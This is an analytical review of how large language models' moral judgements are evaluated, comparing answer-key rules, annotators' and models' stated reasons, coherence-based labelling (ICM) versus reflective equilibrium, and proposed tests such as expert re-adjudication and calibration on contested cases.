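Two papers by the same researchers, published a month apart in 2025, show how much can depend on the rule for combining annotations into an answer key. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, July 2025) counted a moral foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. By this standard, large language models missed many cases. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments labelled with sanctity, the paper's name for the purity foundation, while a small fine-tuned classifier missed 13.1%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning was still better than prompting.

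In August, Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used more than 250,000 annotations by almost 700 people on over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. A Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's method supplied the answer key and the annotators' error rates. With this key, Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 7.9% of sanctity in the Reddit comments. Averaged over the three language models tested, five foundations and three collections, the results were:

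| | Missed moral content | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 19.4% | 16.1% |
| Human annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% |

The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising texts that express a foundation and those that don't. GPT-5 mini, a fourth model tested only on news, ranked near the middle on three of the five foundations.

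Both results could describe the same behaviour. Suppose that 5% of comments really express sanctity, and that three people read each comment and err independently at the rates in the Bayesian analysis, missing 55.4% of the comments that express sanctity and wrongly marking 3.7% of the rest. About 14% of all comments will then be marked by at least one person, and 71% of those comments will be false alarms. A model with Claude's error rates from the Bayesian analysis would leave most of the marked comments unmarked, and the July rule would count each of these as a miss. The model's apparent miss rate would be about 67%, close to the reported 69.5%. If only 2% of comments really expressed sanctity, it would be 79%.

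This calculation takes the Bayesian error rates as given, but Skorski and Landowska estimated them with the tested model included as one more annotator, so its answers helped to determine the key that they scored it against. The news passages have only 1.3 human annotations each on average, so many have just one person's answer and the model's. If 30% of news passages express care, and one person says that a passage doesn't but Claude says it does, the estimated error rates imply a 64% chance that Claude is right. The three main models also ranked at the 97th percentile or above for care on the news passages, their highest ranks on that foundation apart from their perfect ones on Reddit.

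Like Dawid and Skene's original method, the Bayesian version treats differences of opinion as errors. But annotators may "miss" moral content because they have a narrower idea of what counts as moral. One Reddit commenter asked whether Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complained that France had done little to support earlier uprisings. No annotator marked any moral language, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Someone could reasonably read the comment as political criticism based on moral concerns, or as a question about foreign policy.

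In another example, a commenter calls a therapist's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful". The Reddit corpus has a separate label, "thin morality", for moral judgements that fit none of the foundations, and Skórski and Landowska counted it as no foundation in their July paper. So the annotators may have recognised the moral judgement without finding a suitable foundation. Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the commenter treats confidentiality as sacred.

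To check the finding, Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review a selection of posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than people had. The expert judged the AI correct in most cases, although the paper gives no count. This supports the claim that annotators overlook some moral content, but not the estimated miss rates, because the posts were not a random sample. The review also could not reveal moral content that people found and the AI missed. Because there was only one expert, it is unclear whether others would agree.

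The Bayesian evaluation uses only English texts, and the task is to notice a moral concern rather than resolve it. A model could reliably detect that a story about quitting without notice raises questions of loyalty and still give bad advice about whether to quit.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Even a perfect answer key would record only verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) also asked people and models for their reasons. They selected 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each part, and had three people from a pool of five label each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88 to 89% of cases, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

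For three parts of ETHICS, the annotators and models chose their reasons from a fixed list. Where they could choose several moral principles, overlap is the number of principles both chose divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. The other rows give the share of cases in which both gave the same reason.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
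| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, cases about duties | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Main reason, cases about duties | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Reason, cases about justice | 73% | 65% | 76% |

People also chose different principles from one another, which makes the low overlap between people and models less striking. The middle column also includes four weaker open models. The models' preference for particular reasons is better evidence of a difference. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9% of answers), while frontier models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). Models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

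In one case, someone at a toll booth says they don't have to pay because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't remove the duty to pay the toll, but every model called it morally wrong. A model that rejects excuses because they mention wrongdoing might also reject a good one, such as a person saying they can't return a borrowed bicycle because someone stole it.

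Machidon and colleagues do not treat the stated reasons as evidence of what caused the verdicts, so the toll-booth case doesn't show that models would make this mistake. Contrast sets like Fitzgerald's would test this more directly, by changing whether an excuse is relevant while keeping the theft in the story. The categories are also open to interpretation, because an excuse can be both irrelevant and morally wrong. The human reasons came from five people with a broadly Central European background, who may not be typical.

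Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a survey based on moral foundations theory and also found that models relied on different foundations than a nationally representative sample of people did. The difference grew with the models' capabilities. A human answer key cannot show whether such a difference is an improvement. If a more capable model departs from the key because it accounts for a consideration that annotators overlooked, it loses the same points as a model with strange priorities.

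### Case judgements, coherence and reflective equilibrium

Choosing an answer key raises the question of what justifies a moral judgement. Supervised learning relies on people's judgements of cases, while ICM relies on how well the verdicts fit together. In reflective equilibrium, which Qiu and colleagues liken to the result of coherence optimisation, people can revise both their principles and their judgements of cases.

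Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to quit without notice but acceptable to dismiss a worker without notice. She also accepts the principle that people who end an arrangement should give others time to prepare, which conflicts with her view of dismissal. She could decide that employers owe notice too, or limit the principle to people whose departure would be hard to cover. She then tests the revised view on further cases, such as a worker who quits because of unpaid wages, and keeps revising until her principles and judgements support one another.

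ICM resembles only part of this process. It has no explicit principles to revise, and the researcher fixes the rules of consistency in advance. It also begins with random labels instead of judgements that someone has thought about and is prepared to defend.

The classic objection to justifying beliefs by coherence is that a coherent set can be wrong. An employer might believe that workers owe loyalty, that employers owe only wages, and that it is therefore fine to dismiss a worker without notice but a betrayal for a worker to resign without it. These beliefs support one another, and so do the opposite beliefs of a worker who thinks that only employers owe notice. If there is a fact about who owes notice, the two sets can't both be right.

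One reply from defenders of reflective equilibrium is that the process starts from considered judgements, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake, and that such judgements deserve some trust before anyone checks whether they fit together. Excluding judgements made with a personal stake would rule out the employer's self-interested view, but a prejudice that everyone in a society shares can survive calm reflection.

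Others require moral beliefs to fit with non-moral knowledge too. The employer may assume that dismissed workers quickly find other jobs, and evidence to the contrary would undermine his view. This requirement excludes many coherent but mistaken positions, but it can't exclude them all, because two people may agree on every fact about the job market and still disagree about what employers owe.

Another reply is that reflective equilibrium has no alternative, because people can test a moral belief only against other beliefs. Anyone who rejects a coherent view has to appeal to some judgement of their own. That is a good reason to use the method, but not to think that its results are true. Some philosophers accept this and hold that a correct moral view is simply one that would survive full reflection. On that account the objection fails, but people with different starting points may end up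 with different correct views.

These replies apply to ICM only in part. Its counterpart to considered judgements is the base model's initial sense of which verdicts are likely, and the way ICM calculates its score can weaken even that. Qiu and colleagues relate this to a philosophical debate about whether beliefs may support one another in both directions, which some consider circular. A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model always gives two claims the same verdict, and before seeing either label it considers "both true" 1% likely and "both false" 99% likely:

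| Labels | ICM: each label given the other | Qiu and colleagues: the first label, then the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Both false | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |

ICM's mutual predictability is perfect for both sets of labels, because each claim fully supports the other. The method of Qiu and colleagues also counts how plausible the first claim is without that support, so it scores "both false" higher. But it estimates plausibility from the pretraining text, which contains more than considered judgements.

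Some evidence suggests that false answers do fit together less well, at least in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related problems. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rated the deceptive solutions as more likely when it judged them directly. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped the same model predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. They call these experiments preliminary, and the result may not carry over to ethics. Correct solutions to related mathematical problems all follow the same rules, while each wrong solution can go wrong in its own way, but moral judgements based on a prejudice can be as consistent with one another as those based on a principle.

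### Tests that would separate the methods

**Expert re-adjudication.** To find out which of two methods is more accurate, reviewers need to examine only the cases on which the methods disagree. If the methods give different verdicts on a share *d* of cases, and reviewers find the first method right in a share *r* of those, its lead in accuracy is

$$d\,(2r - 1)$$

Suppose two methods disagree on 240 of 2,000 cases, or 12%, and reviewers favour the first in 144 of the 240, or 60%. The first method is then 2.4 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Unlike the check by Skorski and Landowska, this procedure covers disagreements in both directions. The reviewers should not know which method gave which verdict, and they should include people with different moral outlooks. They should also be able to say that a case has no single right verdict, and the formula excludes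 such cases. The procedure can't detect mistakes that both methods make, so reviewers would have to check a sample of the cases where the methods agree to estimate how accurate either one is.

Researchers could plant errors by starting with undisputed cases and reversing a known number of training labels. In one version they would reverse labels at random, and in another they would reverse only labels for cases about reading a partner's messages. The test labels would stay correct, so a model would lose points for copying an error. The random errors should have little effect on a supervised model's answers, but the model should copy the concentrated ones.

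ICM uses no labels, so corrupting only the training labels would wrongly make it look immune to errors in general. Researchers would have to put the error in the base model's training text instead. They could train a copy of the base model further on stories that excuse reading a partner's messages, run ICM with the original and the copy, and compare the verdicts. This would directly measure how much ICM amplifies a slight bias in the text.

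**Held-out communities.** Bulla and colleagues compared the methods on new topics but kept the same annotators, whereas Fu and Rizoiu changed both. To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers need new people to judge the same cases, as the Indian workers did for ETHICS. If a supervised model's lead disappears when people from another community supply the answer key, the model had probably learned the original annotators' views or mistakes. Some of the new communities should be ones that write little online, because a base model's training data may already include the opinions of the others. The test also needs cases on which the original annotators disagreed, which the ETHICS filter removed.

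**Calibration on contested cases.** A method is well calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts that 60% of people would say "wrong", about 60% of people do. Testing this requires many verdicts per case. The competition on disagreement showed that panels of five are too small. With 100 people, the measured share differs from the true share by only about four percentage points on average when the population splits 60/40.

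Researchers should measure how far each prediction is from the observed share as well as calibration, because a method could be perfectly calibrated by predicting the overall average for every case, without distinguishing between cases. A single ICM label, treated as a prediction that everyone agrees, would be off by at least 40 points on a 60/40 case. A fairer test would compare a supervised model trained on soft labels with either the base model's probabilities or labels that ICM produced separately for different groups.
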